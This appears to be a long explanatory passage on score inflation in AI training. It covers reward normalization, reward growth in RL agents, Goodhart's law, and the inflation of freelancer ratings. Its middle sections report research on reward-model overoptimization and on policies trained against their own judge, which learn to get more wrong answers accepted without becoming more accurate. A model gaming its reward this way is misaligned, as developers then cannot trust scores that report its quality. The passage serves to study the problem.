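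A fixed reward threshold still doesn't transfer well between datasets. A threshold set to keep 30% of the answers in one half of HelpSteer kept 26 to 35% of those in the other half, but 46 to 60% of those in HelpSteer2 for five of the six models. The two datasets' answers come from different sources, so some of this increase may reflect better answers.

Human ratings can supply the missing zero point. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models with and without each prompt's average rating as a target. At the larger of two sizes, the model trained with the averages selected answers rated 0.12 points higher, but it was slightly less accurate at ranking answers to the same prompt (75.3% against 76.1%). Common benchmarks measure this accuracy, so a developer who relied on it alone would have chosen the worse model for selecting data.

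Both the level and the spread of scores vary between prompts. Balashankar and colleagues took ten random prompts from a dataset of helpfulness conversations, generated 100 answers to each, and plotted every answer's score against its rank. They call a reward model calibrated if the points lie on a diagonal line, so that an answer better than 80% of the others scores 0.8. (In another sense of the word, a model is calibrated if 80% of the answers it scores 0.8 are correct.) For most of the prompts, the points lay far from the line, and the distance varied between prompts.

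The sample is small and the standard is strict. Training on comparisons doesn't guarantee evenly spaced scores, and if the answers to one prompt really are nearly equal in quality, their scores should be close together. But the finding shows that an extra point can move an answer above many others on one prompt and above few on another.

Their remedy is to replace each score with the share of the starting model's answers that it beats. This share stays the same under any increasing transformation of the scores, including shifts, rescalings and nonlinear stretching. Using it also gives $\beta$ the same meaning on every prompt. In their idealized model, where no two answers tie, a policy trained on these shares with $\beta = 0.1$ would beat the starting model about 90% of the time at a KL divergence of about 1.3, whichever reward model supplied the ranking. Wins are determined by that same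 ranking, so the figures would be the same even if the ranking were wrong.

In practice, one has to estimate the share from a sample. With the 100 answers per prompt that Balashankar and colleagues used, their error bound guarantees that the estimate is within about 0.14 of the true share with 95% probability. Judged by a larger model, the resulting policies had higher win rates than the alternatives on helpfulness and harmlessness, and about the same on summarization.

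### Rewards that grow on a schedule

In *Reward Inflation*, Lee and colleagues deliberately change the reward scale while training agents to play video games and control simulated robots. The agents learn by repeatedly sampling from a replay buffer, a store of past experiences. In the main setting, rewards grow by 2% every 100,000 steps, but the buffer keeps each reward at the scale in force when the agent earned it.

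Without the buffer, this would be a plain redenomination in many small steps. With it, the currency changes but old balances do not convert. In a buffer that covers the last million steps, the newest rewards are 22% larger than equivalent rewards at the old end, so recent experience has more influence on what the agent learns. The ratio between two experiences depends only on how far apart they are:

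$$\frac{I(g_2)}{I(g_1)} = (1 + \tilde\rho)^{\,g_2 - g_1}$$

where $I(g)$ is the factor applied at step $g$ and $\tilde\rho$ is the growth rate per step. Had Lee and colleagues rescaled the stored rewards as well, this effect would have disappeared.

Their terms "nominal" and "real" overstate the parallel with wages, because a real wage is measured in goods, while their real reward is just the unscaled reward. If a game's points were a poor guide to what the developer wanted, the "real" reward would be an equally poor guide. Their "reward inflation" also differs from score inflation as defined here, because the whole increase comes from a known multiplier that anyone can divide out.

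Across 30 Atari games, with eight runs per game, the agents' average score rose from 219.5 without reward growth to 244.8 with 2% growth, on a scale where 100 is human performance. Lee and colleagues always measured performance with the original rewards, so the larger rewards in training could not raise the scores directly. The effect varied widely between games. The score more than doubled on Kung-Fu Master but fell from 621 to 63 on Private Eye.

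Their controller, Fed, sets the growth rate on the pattern of the Taylor rule, a formula that sets a central bank's interest rate according to how far inflation and output are from their targets. Fed tracks the size of the agent's gradients, which show how strongly the current data push the network to change. Let $m$ be the ratio of their recent size to their longer-term average, and $m_{\text{prev}}$ its previous value. The new rate is

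$$\rho_{\text{new}} = \rho^* - 0.2\,(m - 1) - 0.2\,(m - m_{\text{prev}})$$

where $\rho^*$ is the 2% target. If $m$ rises from 1 to 1.05, each correction takes off one percentage point and the formula gives zero. The controller then moves 17% of the way from its old rate to the new one, so a rate of 2% would fall to 1.66%. (A central bank raises interest rates to bring inflation down. Fed has no interest rate and sets inflation directly.) On a task where agents improve quickly at the start, it briefly made rewards shrink, and on a slow one it raised the rate. It brought the Atari average to 247.2, barely above the fixed rate.

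Lee and colleagues tried more rates on eight simulated robot tasks, with ten runs each:

| Growth per 100,000 steps | Normalized score |
|---|---|
| −2% | 36.8 |
| 0% | 68.6 |
| 1% | 79.8 |
| 2% | 81.3 |
| 3% | 71.5 |
| 5% | 71.5 |
| 10% | 46.6 |
| Fed, with a 2% target | 92.8 |

The normalized score makes the differences look large because it sets the worst method tested on each task to 0 and the best to 100. For one running robot, 2% growth raised the actual score by 2.4%, from 15,241 to 15,607. Fed improved on no growth by an average of 7.3% across the tasks, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8% to 13.8%. With another learning algorithm, TD3, final scores improved less consistently.

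It is not entirely clear why growth helps. Lee and colleagues suggest two mechanisms: extra weight on recent experience, and larger gradients, which may prevent neurons from going permanently silent. They compare the second effect to the Phillips curve, the observation that unemployment tends to be lower when inflation is higher. Silent neurons became rarer as the growth rate rose, but other methods reduced them much further without consistently improving performance. The agents used Adam, an optimizer that divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes, which should cancel most of a slow increase in their size. The evidence for recency is stronger. When the researchers left the rewards unchanged and drew recent experiences more often, the normalized score was 76.8, about two thirds of the way from 68.6 to 81.3.

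Extra weight on recent experience can also mislead an agent. Lee and colleagues tested agents in a small grid world with a nearby goal worth 0.25 and a distant one worth 1. Without reward growth, 19% of 32 runs ended with a policy that reached the nearby goal more often. That share rose to 28% at 10% growth per 100,000 steps, 94% at 50% growth, and all runs at 100% growth. Reducing random exploration more slowly lowered the share to zero at 10% growth, but only to 59% at 50% growth.

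This may happen because the agent's reward estimates go out of date. At 50% growth, rewards quadruple in about 342,000 steps. An agent that has not visited the distant goal for 350,000 steps still estimates its reward at no more than 1, while the nearby goal now gives 1.03. The agent is like someone who compares this year's wage offer with one from years ago without adjusting for inflation.

The growth also cannot continue forever, since the agent's estimates of future reward would have to grow without limit. Lee and colleagues argue that if the growth stops and the old rewards leave the buffer, ordinary learning resumes with all rewards uniformly larger and the best policy unchanged. On this argument, the change in scale affects learning only until the old rewards are gone.

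All of these agents learned from stored experience, and Lee and colleagues leave methods that use only fresh attempts to future work. The effect would probably vanish for language models trained with GRPO, because the answers in a group are scored together and any factor common to their rewards cancels.

### Normalizing the reward

The usual protection against changes of scale is to normalize rewards by subtracting an average and dividing by a standard deviation. Group-relative scoring computes these statistics within each prompt, while other methods compute them over a batch or keep running estimates during training. If the statistics come from the same period as the rewards, normalizing can cancel the change of scale exactly. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) proves that a new scale and offset in every training period do not affect standard policy-gradient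 learning, provided that each period's rewards are normalized with that period's own mean and standard deviation.

Running estimates lag behind changes in the rewards. If a judge suddenly starts scoring every answer two points higher, ordinary answers look better than average until the running mean catches up. *K-Score* (2026) calls such methods heuristic and notes that they struggle when the reward distribution changes during learning, which normally happens as the policy improves. Lee and colleagues also tested reward normalization on the robot tasks, where it scored 64.1, slightly below the 68.6 of agents trained on unmodified rewards.

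Normalization also discards differences that may matter. Three answers with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 get advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do three answers with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) uses these two groups to argue against dividing by the standard deviation when the size of the gap between rewards carries information about quality. In a diagnostic run, training without this division improved faster and peaked higher.

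*ViRA* shows that when one answer scores lower than the others in its group, and the others are tied, its advantage does not depend on the size of the gap. In a group of twelve, the advantage is about −3.3 whether the answer trails by a whole point or by a thousandth. If the thousandth is noise in the reward model, that noise still pushes the policy strongly away from the answer. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved both the quality and the variety of answers when the reward came from a preference-trained model, but made little difference when the rewards were reliable. Without the division, however, the signal depends on the reward's arbitrary units.

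A developer who watches normalized rewards will also miss score inflation, because their average is zero by construction, whether the answers improve, the answers get worse, or the judge becomes lenient. Adjusting wages for inflation requires a price index, which uses data other than the wages themselves. Normalization only divides the scores by their own spread, so it can remove a change of units without revealing whether a point still represents the same quality.

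## How training against a score weakens its link to quality

Rescaling a score doesn't change the quality of the answers, but training against it can, because training selects for answers that score well, and some answers score well for reasons other than quality. Central banks had a similar problem in the 1970s, when they began to use money supply statistics to guide policy.

### Goodhart's law

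In 1970 Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, estimated how much money people in Britain held at given levels of income and interest rates. The relationship looked stable for M1, a narrow measure of money, and £M3, a broad one that includes interest-bearing bank deposits. The Bank therefore argued that it could control the money supply through interest rates alone, and that direct limits on bank lending should be abolished. The limits ended in 1971. Within two years £M3 was growing far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain.

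As Goodhart recounts in *Whither Now?* (1997), much of the reason was probably that banks were now free to compete for deposits. They offered such high rates that some customers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money, which added to £M3 without anyone buying anything. M1 kept its old relationship with incomes.

Similar relationships broke down in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974. The breakdown was almost always worst for the measure that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. At a conference in Australia in 1975, Goodhart jokingly stated this as a law that an established pattern in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

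The British government nevertheless centred its policy on £M3 after 1979, although the Bank warned that the relationship was unreliable. In the summer of 1980 the government removed a remaining control on deposits. The Bank expected £M3 to rise by a little over 2% in a month, but it rose by nearly 5%. Incomes did not surge similarly. Inflation fell at about the rate the government had wanted, even though £M3 was well above its target.

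People often quote the law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which *Goodhart's law* (2018) traces to a 1997 work by Strathern. This wording is stronger than Goodhart's original. £M3 stopped being a guide to incomes but remained a good measure of bank deposits. Goodhart also wrote only that a relationship tends to collapse under pressure, so mild pressure may do little harm. His evidence did not show that targeting alone caused the collapse, because Britain published no monetary targets until 1976 and the lending reform had changed how banks behaved.

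Goodhart based his law on a few observations rather than a theory. Nearly fifty years later, *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) supplied a formal model. In the model, a statistician fits a prediction formula to honest data, and people who know the formula then pay to alter their own inputs. Suppose one input has slope $k$ in the formula, each point of the prediction is worth one unit of money to the person, and exaggerating the input by $m$ costs $cm^2/2$. The person gains $km$ before this cost, so the best choice is $m = k/c$, which raises the prediction by $k^2/c$. With several inputs, the total error is proportional to the sum of the squared slopes. People therefore manipulate an input more when the formula relies on it more.

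In this simple case everyone's prediction rises by the same amount, which is pure score inflation, and the statistician can correct it by lowering the formula's intercept. If the cost depends on the percentage by which people exaggerate, the statistician has to lower the slopes instead. Hennessy and Goodhart also find that standard cross-validation misses the problem, because it tests the formula on held-back data that nobody has manipulated either. A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set has the same limitation, because it is measured before training has pushed the policy toward the reward model's mistakes.

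### Why selection finds overrated answers

Nearly every score contains some error, so choosing the highest-scoring answer means choosing partly for quality and partly for error. Suppose the score is quality plus an independent random error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. The top-scoring answer out of 100 will score on average about 3.5 standard deviations of quality above the mean. On average, half of that margin is error, so the score overstates the answer's quality by about 1.8 standard deviations.

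*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) calls this the regressional variant and notes that no imperfect measure can avoid it. It is fairly harmless on its own. In the example, stronger selection still improves the answers, but quality rises only half as fast as the score.

Their other three variants can do more damage. In the extremal variant, selection reaches unusual cases where the old relationship between score and quality no longer holds. For example, a reward model that learned from short answers might treat length as a sign of thoroughness and overrate a rambling answer ten times as long. In the causal variant, someone changes the measure without changing what it used to indicate, as when a teacher alters students' grades. In the adversarial variant, another party with different goals exploits the measure. According to a popular story, people in colonial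 India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. A policy can exploit a score without having goals of its own, because training selects for whatever behavior scores well.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* gives a small example of how this can go wrong. A model can give three answers to a prompt. It gives a good answer 49% of the time, a mediocre one 49% of the time, and a bad one 2% of the time. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model's score is 60% quality and 40% some spurious feature, on which the answers rate 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. The scores are then:

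- good answer: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62
- mediocre answer: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.48
- bad answer: 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.64

The bad answer has the highest score, but this is hard to notice before training because the model almost never gives it. Across the answers the model does give, the correlation between score and quality is 0.88. A developer who tested the reward model on a sample of those answers would probably be satisfied.

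The formula for training with a KL penalty, worked through earlier for two answers, also applies to these three. A smaller KL coefficient means stronger selection, with these results:

| KL coefficient | Good | Mediocre | Bad | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 89% | 5% | 5% | 0.61 | 0.86 |
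| 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Approaching 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

At first, training mostly replaces mediocre answers with good ones, so average score and average quality both rise. Once the mediocre answers are gone, the only way to score higher is to replace good answers with bad ones. The average score keeps rising, but quality falls, and below a coefficient of about 0.008 the model is worse than it was before training. By then the correlation between score and quality has gone from 0.88 to almost −1, although the reward model has not changed.

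Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured such a rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings would have been expensive, so they let a large reward model stand in for people and treated its scores as true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimized a policy against those, and tracked the large model's scores. They used two methods of optimization: reinforcement learning, and best-of-n, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in quality followed these curves:

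$$\text{best-of-}n:\; d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad \text{reinforcement learning}:\; d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the results, and this $\beta$ is not the KL coefficient. Under best-of-n, quality peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, and the gain disappears at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, the gain lasts until about 2.7 times the peak distance, because the logarithm grows slowly.

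These experiments used a model's score as the measure of true quality, so the exact curves may not hold for human judgment. The general pattern has held up, however. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) cites later work that documented it in training methods without a separate reward model, and other studies which found that combining several reward models reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

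### A model that grades itself

Developers who have no answer key sometimes let a model judge its own answers and train it on those judgments. Zhou tested this with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. Zhou had the model answer without reasoning at length, which kept its accuracy at about 21% and left many wrong answers to study.

In each round of training, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and judged them without seeing the solutions. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of answers, then made the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. After two rounds, Zhou compared the judge's verdicts on 1,319 new questions with the correct solutions. The share of answers the judge accepted had risen from 71.6% to 93.8%, averaged over three runs, while accuracy had gone from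 20.9% to 20.2%.

The difference between the pass rate and the accuracy depends on two kinds of mistake. Let $a$ be the accuracy, $f$ the false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts) and $m$ the false-negative rate (the share of correct answers that it rejects). The pass rate $p$ counts the correct answers the judge accepts plus the wrong ones it accepts:

$$p = a(1 - m) + (1 - a)f$$

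Subtracting $a$ from both sides gives the gap:

$$p - a = (1 - a)f - am$$

Before training, the judge accepted 65.1% of wrong answers and rejected about 3.6% of correct ones, so the gap was 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036, or about 0.51. The gap is largest when the judge accepts everything ($f = 1$ and $m = 0$), so it can never exceed $1 - a$. This ceiling is true by arithmetic, since a pass rate cannot exceed 100%, although Zhou calls it a falsifiable bound. By the end of training, the gap had reached 0.735, close to the ceiling of 0.791 at the starting accuracy.

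When Zhou used a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge on a subset of 128 questions, it accepted 65% of the wrong answers written before training and 89% of those written afterwards, so growing leniency in the judge alone does not explain the increase. The number of wrong answers hardly changed. The newly accepted wrong answers were neatly laid out but contained arithmetic mistakes. They were also shorter on average than the wrong answers the judge had accepted before, so padding is an unlikely explanation.

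As a control, Zhou repeated the training with the same data and method but rewarded answers that matched the correct solution. Accuracy rose by 0.03, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy changed by less than 0.01. When the judge's verdict was the reward, the pass rate rose by 0.14 in this comparison and accuracy stayed flat. DPO alone therefore does not explain the inflation.

The effect does not always occur. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B, a larger model from another developer, the pass rate rose by between 0.16 and 0.21 in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two. Accuracy stayed at about 24% in all five.

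Selecting outputs by score can also widen the gap between score and quality, even without training. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, judge them, and submit one it accepted. The gap between the judge's pass rate and the true pass rate was 0.20 with one program to choose from and 0.59 with 16. The share of submitted programs that passed the real tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

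### More judges, or a judge that solves the problem

An obvious defence is to use several different judges. Zhou formed a panel from Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, which come from three different developers, and accepted an answer only if all three did. In one run, the panel accepted 44% of the wrong answers before training and 55% afterwards, even though the policy had trained only against the Qwen judge. Requiring unanimity also excluded correct answers. The panel accepted only about 64% of them after training, so its verdict was a poor guide to whether an answer was right.

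Training against the panel itself raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%, and a larger Qwen model outside the panel also accepted wrong answers more often. Zhou's explanation is that all the judges respond to how plausible an answer looks, so each judge, and therefore the panel, is more likely to accept a more plausible answer, however many votes the panel requires. This explanation is only approximate, since the Llama judge accepted wrong answers much less often than the other two, but the judges did tend to accept the same wrong answers.

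Telling the judge to work out the problem before giving its verdict did not help much, as it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. It accepted only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer first and accept the policy's answer only if the two matched, even though it had access to the policy's answer throughout.

Zhou concludes that seeing the policy's answer had anchored the judge, biasing it towards that answer. But this procedure also replaces the judge's opinion with an exact comparison, which leaves no room for leniency. Even so, the judge must have worked out most of its answers independently, because it would have accepted everything if it had simply copied the policy's answer.

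Zhou also used a stricter reward, in which the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the policy did not become more accurate.

The remedy also requires a judge that can solve the problem. In these tests, the judge could reason at more length than the policy and solved 93% of the problems, while the policy solved 21%. In the coding experiment, writing a solution first reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for a judge with 8 billion parameters. For the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose programs were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 0.59 to 0.64. The remedy is even harder to apply to a task such as writing a letter of condolence, which has no single correct answer to match.

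### When the gap stays small

Zhou's largest gaps all came from models that were wrong most of the time. The gap was much smaller when the same 4-billion-parameter model could reason at length, and it was slightly negative on TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions.

| Setting | Starting accuracy | Ceiling on the gap | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B model, little reasoning | 21% | 0.79 | 0.74 | 91% |
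| 8B model, little reasoning | 32% | 0.68 | 0.62 | 93% |
| 4B model, full reasoning | 84% | 0.16 | 0.09 | 54% |
| 4B model, factual questions | 89% | 0.11 | −0.04 | Not reported |

The gap can be small even when the judge is poor. With full reasoning, the judge still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, but the gap was small because there were few of them. If the same policy moved on to harder problems and made more mistakes, the gap could widen even if the judge's error rates stayed the same.

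Agnihotri and Kapoor provide better evidence that a judge's scores can stay linked to quality while a model trains against them. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on competition mathematics with a much larger judge, which estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The judge never saw the solutions. They had calibrated its estimates on about a thousand labelled answers from other models, then left it unchanged. Over 100 training steps and 25,600 answers, its average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the trained model's true accuracy.

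The policy's accuracy on 500 test problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as with the answer key as the reward (76.9%). With random rewards it reached only 72.8%, so the training procedure alone does not explain the gain. The reward could have overstated the policy's accuracy, since more than a quarter of its test answers were wrong at the start, but this did not happen.

Calibration is probably not the main reason. The adjustment applies an increasing function to each estimate, so it cannot change which of two answers scores higher. If the judge had scored certain wrong answers above correct ones, it would still have done so after calibration, and the policy could have learned to write those wrong answers. Agnihotri and Kapoor also tested a second judge built on the same underlying model, with the same adjustment but less accurate probabilities. Its rewards didn't become inflated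 either, staying 0.09 to 0.13 below the truth. A more likely explanation is that both judges were much stronger than the policy and usually ranked its answers correctly.

The judge was less reliable on hard problems. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained the policy only on problems it usually failed, the judge's average estimate was 0.28, while the true accuracy was 0.17. However, the judge accepted a steady 9 to 10% of wrong answers throughout the 50 steps. It overrated the answers from the start, and training did not make this worse.

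Each of these results comes from a single training run, all of them concern mathematics, and the researchers' own company makes the judge. Still, the results show that a judge can score answers without first committing to its own answer and remain reliable for 100 training steps. Zhou's argument implies that such a judge can be exploited, but not that every policy will learn to exploit it.

### Inflation, compression or debasement?

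In Zhou's main experiment, training raised the answers' scores but not their accuracy. This score inflation affected only wrong answers. In the run for which Zhou gives detailed rates, the judge accepted about 96% of correct answers both before and after training, while the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 65% to 91%.

This also makes it compression, because most answers now get the same verdict. Suppose someone picks one correct and one wrong answer at random and compares the judge's verdicts on them. The rates from that run imply these results:

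| Verdicts on the pair | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts only the correct answer | 34% | 9% |
| Same verdict on both | 64% | 88% |
| Judge accepts only the wrong answer | 2% | 3% |

Debasement requires some better work to rank below worse work. Such reversals became only slightly more common, so there was little debasement on this measure. The judge's scores mostly stopped distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones, but did not often rank the wrong ones higher.

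The three-answer example is a case of debasement without inflation. Each answer keeps its score, so work of the same quality doesn't score higher than before. But training moves probability from the good answer to the bad one that scores higher, until higher-scoring answers are reliably worse.

Subtracting 22 points from the final pass rate in Zhou's experiment would return the average to its starting value, but it would not identify which accepted answers are wrong. Rescoring an anchor set with the frozen judge would not reveal the problem either, because the judge has not changed. The mistakes it now misses are in the new answers, so the developer has to check a sample of those answers against the correct solutions.

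## Why human raters raise their scores

Scores can also rise because the people who give them lower their standards. The best evidence comes from online marketplaces, where customers rate the people they hire and the platforms keep years of records. The people who rate model outputs for AI training work under different pressures, so the marketplace findings may not apply to them.

### Ratings on an online labour market

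Filippas and colleagues studied a website where employers hire freelancers for remote work. At the end of a job, the employer scores the worker from 1 to 5 stars on six criteria, and the website combines the scores into a weighted average. Over six years, the share of workers who received a perfect rating rose from 33% to 85%. The average rating rose from 3.74 stars at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and almost half of that increase came in the first year. Ratings also rose on the four other marketplaces for which the researchers could get data, including one for home rentals.

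The workers may have improved, or the website may have become better at matching them with employers. To find out, the researchers needed a second measure of satisfaction that employers had less reason to inflate.

One such measure, introduced in April 2013, was a private question asking employers whether they would hire the same worker again. The website promised that neither the worker nor future employers would see the answer. About 15% answered "probably not" or "definitely not", although fewer than 4% gave 3 stars or less in public. Of those who answered "definitely not", 28% gave more than 4 stars publicly. Almost nobody gave a low public score and a favorable private answer. From June 2014 the private question used a scale from 0 to 10. Over the next nine months the average private score fell, while the average public score for the same jobs rose slightly.

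The private scores cover only a short period, so Filippas and colleagues also used the written reviews, which span the whole period. They trained a model on 1,492 reviews from the earliest quarter to predict the star rating from the text. For later reviews, the model estimates how many stars an early employer would have given with the same text.

The actual average rose from 3.96 stars to 4.86 over the whole period, while the predicted average rose only to 4.25. Happier employers can account for about 0.29 of the 0.90-star rise. The remaining 0.61 stars, or 68% of the rise, is score inflation. With a larger set of training reviews from later years, the estimate was 57%.

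In a simpler check that needs no model, the researchers compared the ratings that accompanied 7,300 pairs of identical sentences, one from a 2008 review and one from 2015. The later ratings were 0.11 stars higher on average, about half of the overall rise between those years. In the revised version of the study by Filippas and colleagues, for example, employers who called the work "terrible" gave 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

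The estimated share depends on the method. An earlier version of the study, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2017), attributed at least 35 to 45% of the rise to lower standards. Written praise has probably inflated as well. One employer, for example, called a freelancer's code the most impressive in the history of software development. If written praise has inflated, all these estimates are too low.

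The researchers point out that a statistician building a price index can assume that a loaf of bread gives about as much satisfaction in 2020 as in 2000. A labour market has no standard job that someone could rate again every year, so the early reviews have to serve as the fixed reference.

### Why standards fall

A bad rating harms the worker, and the employer can suffer for it too. The worker may complain or refuse further jobs, or the employer may feel guilty. In a survey of employers on the website, 20% said they had felt pressure to leave a better public rating.

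This would explain why ratings are too high, but they would not keep rising unless giving the same rating had worse consequences over time. Filippas and colleagues suggest that it does, because future employers compare a rating with the current average. When the average was 3.74, 4 stars was a mild compliment. By 2016, 4 stars was well below average and could lose the worker jobs, so an employer who thought the work was fine had a reason to give 5. Every employer who did so raised the average further.

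Their formal model is simpler and has only two ratings, good and bad. A job succeeds with probability $q_H$ if the worker is strong and $q_L$ if the worker is weak. Future employers see the worker's latest rating, estimate how likely a success is, and pay accordingly. A bad rating therefore lowers the worker's next wage by some amount $\Delta w$. An employer who honestly reports a failed job gets a fixed benefit $b$ from telling the truth but bears a share $c$ of the worker's loss, and this share differs between employers. The employer gives a good rating for failed work if

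$$b \le c\,\Delta w$$

The wage loss in turn depends on $p$, the share of employers who report failures honestly:

$$\Delta w(p) = \frac{\theta(1-\theta)(q_H-q_L)^2}{k - pk^2}$$

where $\theta$ is the share of strong workers and $k$ is the share of all jobs that fail.

Suppose half the workers are strong, and that strong workers succeed 80% of the time and weak ones 20%, so half of all jobs fail. A successful job is worth 1. If every employer is honest, a worker earns 0.68 after a good rating and 0.32 after a bad one, a loss of 0.36. Let $b$ be 0.09 and let $c$ be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The three quarters of employers with $c$ above 0.25 would then prefer to lie about a failed job. But as lying spreads, a good rating becomes weaker evidence of a strong worker, so the wage loss shrinks and employers have less reason to lie. The market settles when 60% of employers lie about failures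 and the wage loss is 0.225. At that point 80% of all ratings are good, up from 50%, although half the jobs still fail.

If employers adjust gradually, ratings in this model rise quickly at first and then level off, as they did on the website. But the model lacks the spiral that the researchers describe in words, in which a given rating harms the worker more as ratings inflate. With only two ratings, the harm shrinks instead. The spiral needs intermediate ratings, such as the 4 stars that went from a compliment to a criticism. An appendix to the revised version examines how other assumptions change the relation between honesty and the wage loss.

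### When private ratings became public

In March 2015 the website started to show private ratings on workers' profiles. It published only averages and updated them after every five new ratings, so a worker usually could not tell who had given which score. Filippas and colleagues used this change to study why employers might avoid giving low scores. If employers only feared retaliation, publishing anonymous averages should have made little difference, but if they also disliked harming the worker, the private scores should have started to rise.

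The scores rose as soon as they were made public. The researchers again predicted scores from the written reviews, and these predictions hardly changed, so better work probably doesn't explain the rise. After publication, the average gap between actual and predicted scores grew by 0.13 points on a ten-point scale. In the preferred estimate, which compares each employer's ratings before and after the change, the gap widened by 0.07 points at once and by another 0.011 points every month. At that pace the average score would reach the maximum in about seven years, though it would probably take longer because the public ratings rose more slowly as they approached the top.

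The effect is small, about 8% of a standard deviation. The study also had no comparison group of employers whose private ratings stayed private, so another change at the same time could have contributed. The researchers mention that workers may have begun telling employers how much the private scores now mattered. Pressure or better information would then have raised the scores, without any increase in guilt. In the 2022 published version, Filippas and colleagues attribute much of the long-term rise to lower standards but say only that they "consider the likely causes".

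Still, the episode suggests that anonymity alone does not stop inflation. Ratings are useful because they affect who gets hired, but employers are reluctant to give bad ones for the same reason.

### Scales with words

Changing the labels on the scale may work better. *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (Garg and Johari, 2019) analysed a randomized trial on the same labour market with about 66,000 employers. For 90 days in 2018, the website added a question to the private part of its feedback form and showed different versions to different employers. Some employers answered with a number from 0 to 5, while others answered the same question by choosing from six descriptions, from "Terrible" to "Best possible freelancer!" Other versions asked employers to compare the worker with their expectations or with other freelancers they had hired.

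On the numerical scale, 80.6% of ratings were the highest possible. On the verbal scales, the share was never above 35.8%.

A wider spread of ratings could just be noise, so Garg and Johari checked whether employers rehired the workers they had rated. Employers who gave the top number rehired the worker at 1.18 times the average rate, while the figure was 1.56 for those who gave the top rating on the scale that compared freelancers. Employers who gave any number below 5 almost never rehired the worker, so the numerical scale had in effect become pass or fail. On the verbal scales, the rehiring rate fell more smoothly from one rating to the next. The new labels therefore undid some of the compression, which rescaling the old scores could not have done.

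Garg and Johari expected this because people dislike feeling dishonest. If 5 stars has come to mean "acceptable", an employer can give 5 stars for mediocre work without feeling dishonest, but would find it harder to call a mediocre worker the best one they have ever hired.

Another result of the trial is weak evidence against the idea that guilt drives inflation. Some employers saw a note saying that their answer would not affect the freelancer's score. If guilt drove inflation, the note should have made them stricter, but they gave an average of 3.78, against 3.76 for employers who saw the same scale without the note. The evidence is weak because the question was private in both cases, so employers may not have expected their answers to do any harm even without the note.

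It is also unclear how long the improvement would last, because verbal ratings may inflate too, only more slowly. The average verbal rating did not visibly rise during the 90 days, whereas public ratings had risen by about 0.3 stars in the first three months of 2007. But among employers who gave at least ten ratings in the trial, scores rose gradually as they gave more ratings, by perhaps a full point after 100.

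### Do raters of AI answers have the same reasons?

The labour market explanation has two main premises: giving a low rating has some downside for the rater, and the current average determines what counts as low. Neither fits AI feedback very well, because a language model does not lose work over one bad rating and raters usually do not see the ratings others have given.

| Type of feedback | Cost of a low rating to the rater | Pressure to match the current average | Does equal leniency towards all answers cancel? |
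|---|---|---|---|
| Paid comparison of two answers | Very little, since one answer has to lose | None | Yes |
| Paid rating of a single answer | Probably little | Possible, if managers compare raters with each other | No |
| User's thumbs up or down | Probably little | Unlikely, since users rarely see others' votes | No |
| Score from an AI judge | None of the social kind | Only if the judge sees other scores | No |

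The last column refers to raw scores. If the same rater or judge scores every answer in a group of answers to one prompt, group-relative scoring removes any leniency common to those answers.

In this respect, AI feedback resembles film and product reviews more than ratings of freelancers. Filippas and colleagues cite studies in which product ratings are lower and more varied, and sometimes fall over time. But they also cite a study in which fewer guests left bad reviews after hotels began replying to them online, although the hotels had not improved. A friendly chatbot might make some users similarly reluctant to click thumbs down, though this is speculation.

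Paired comparisons offer the best protection against leniency. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the two answers' scores, so equal leniency towards both cancels out. A bias towards one style still affects the result, because it raises the score of only one answer.

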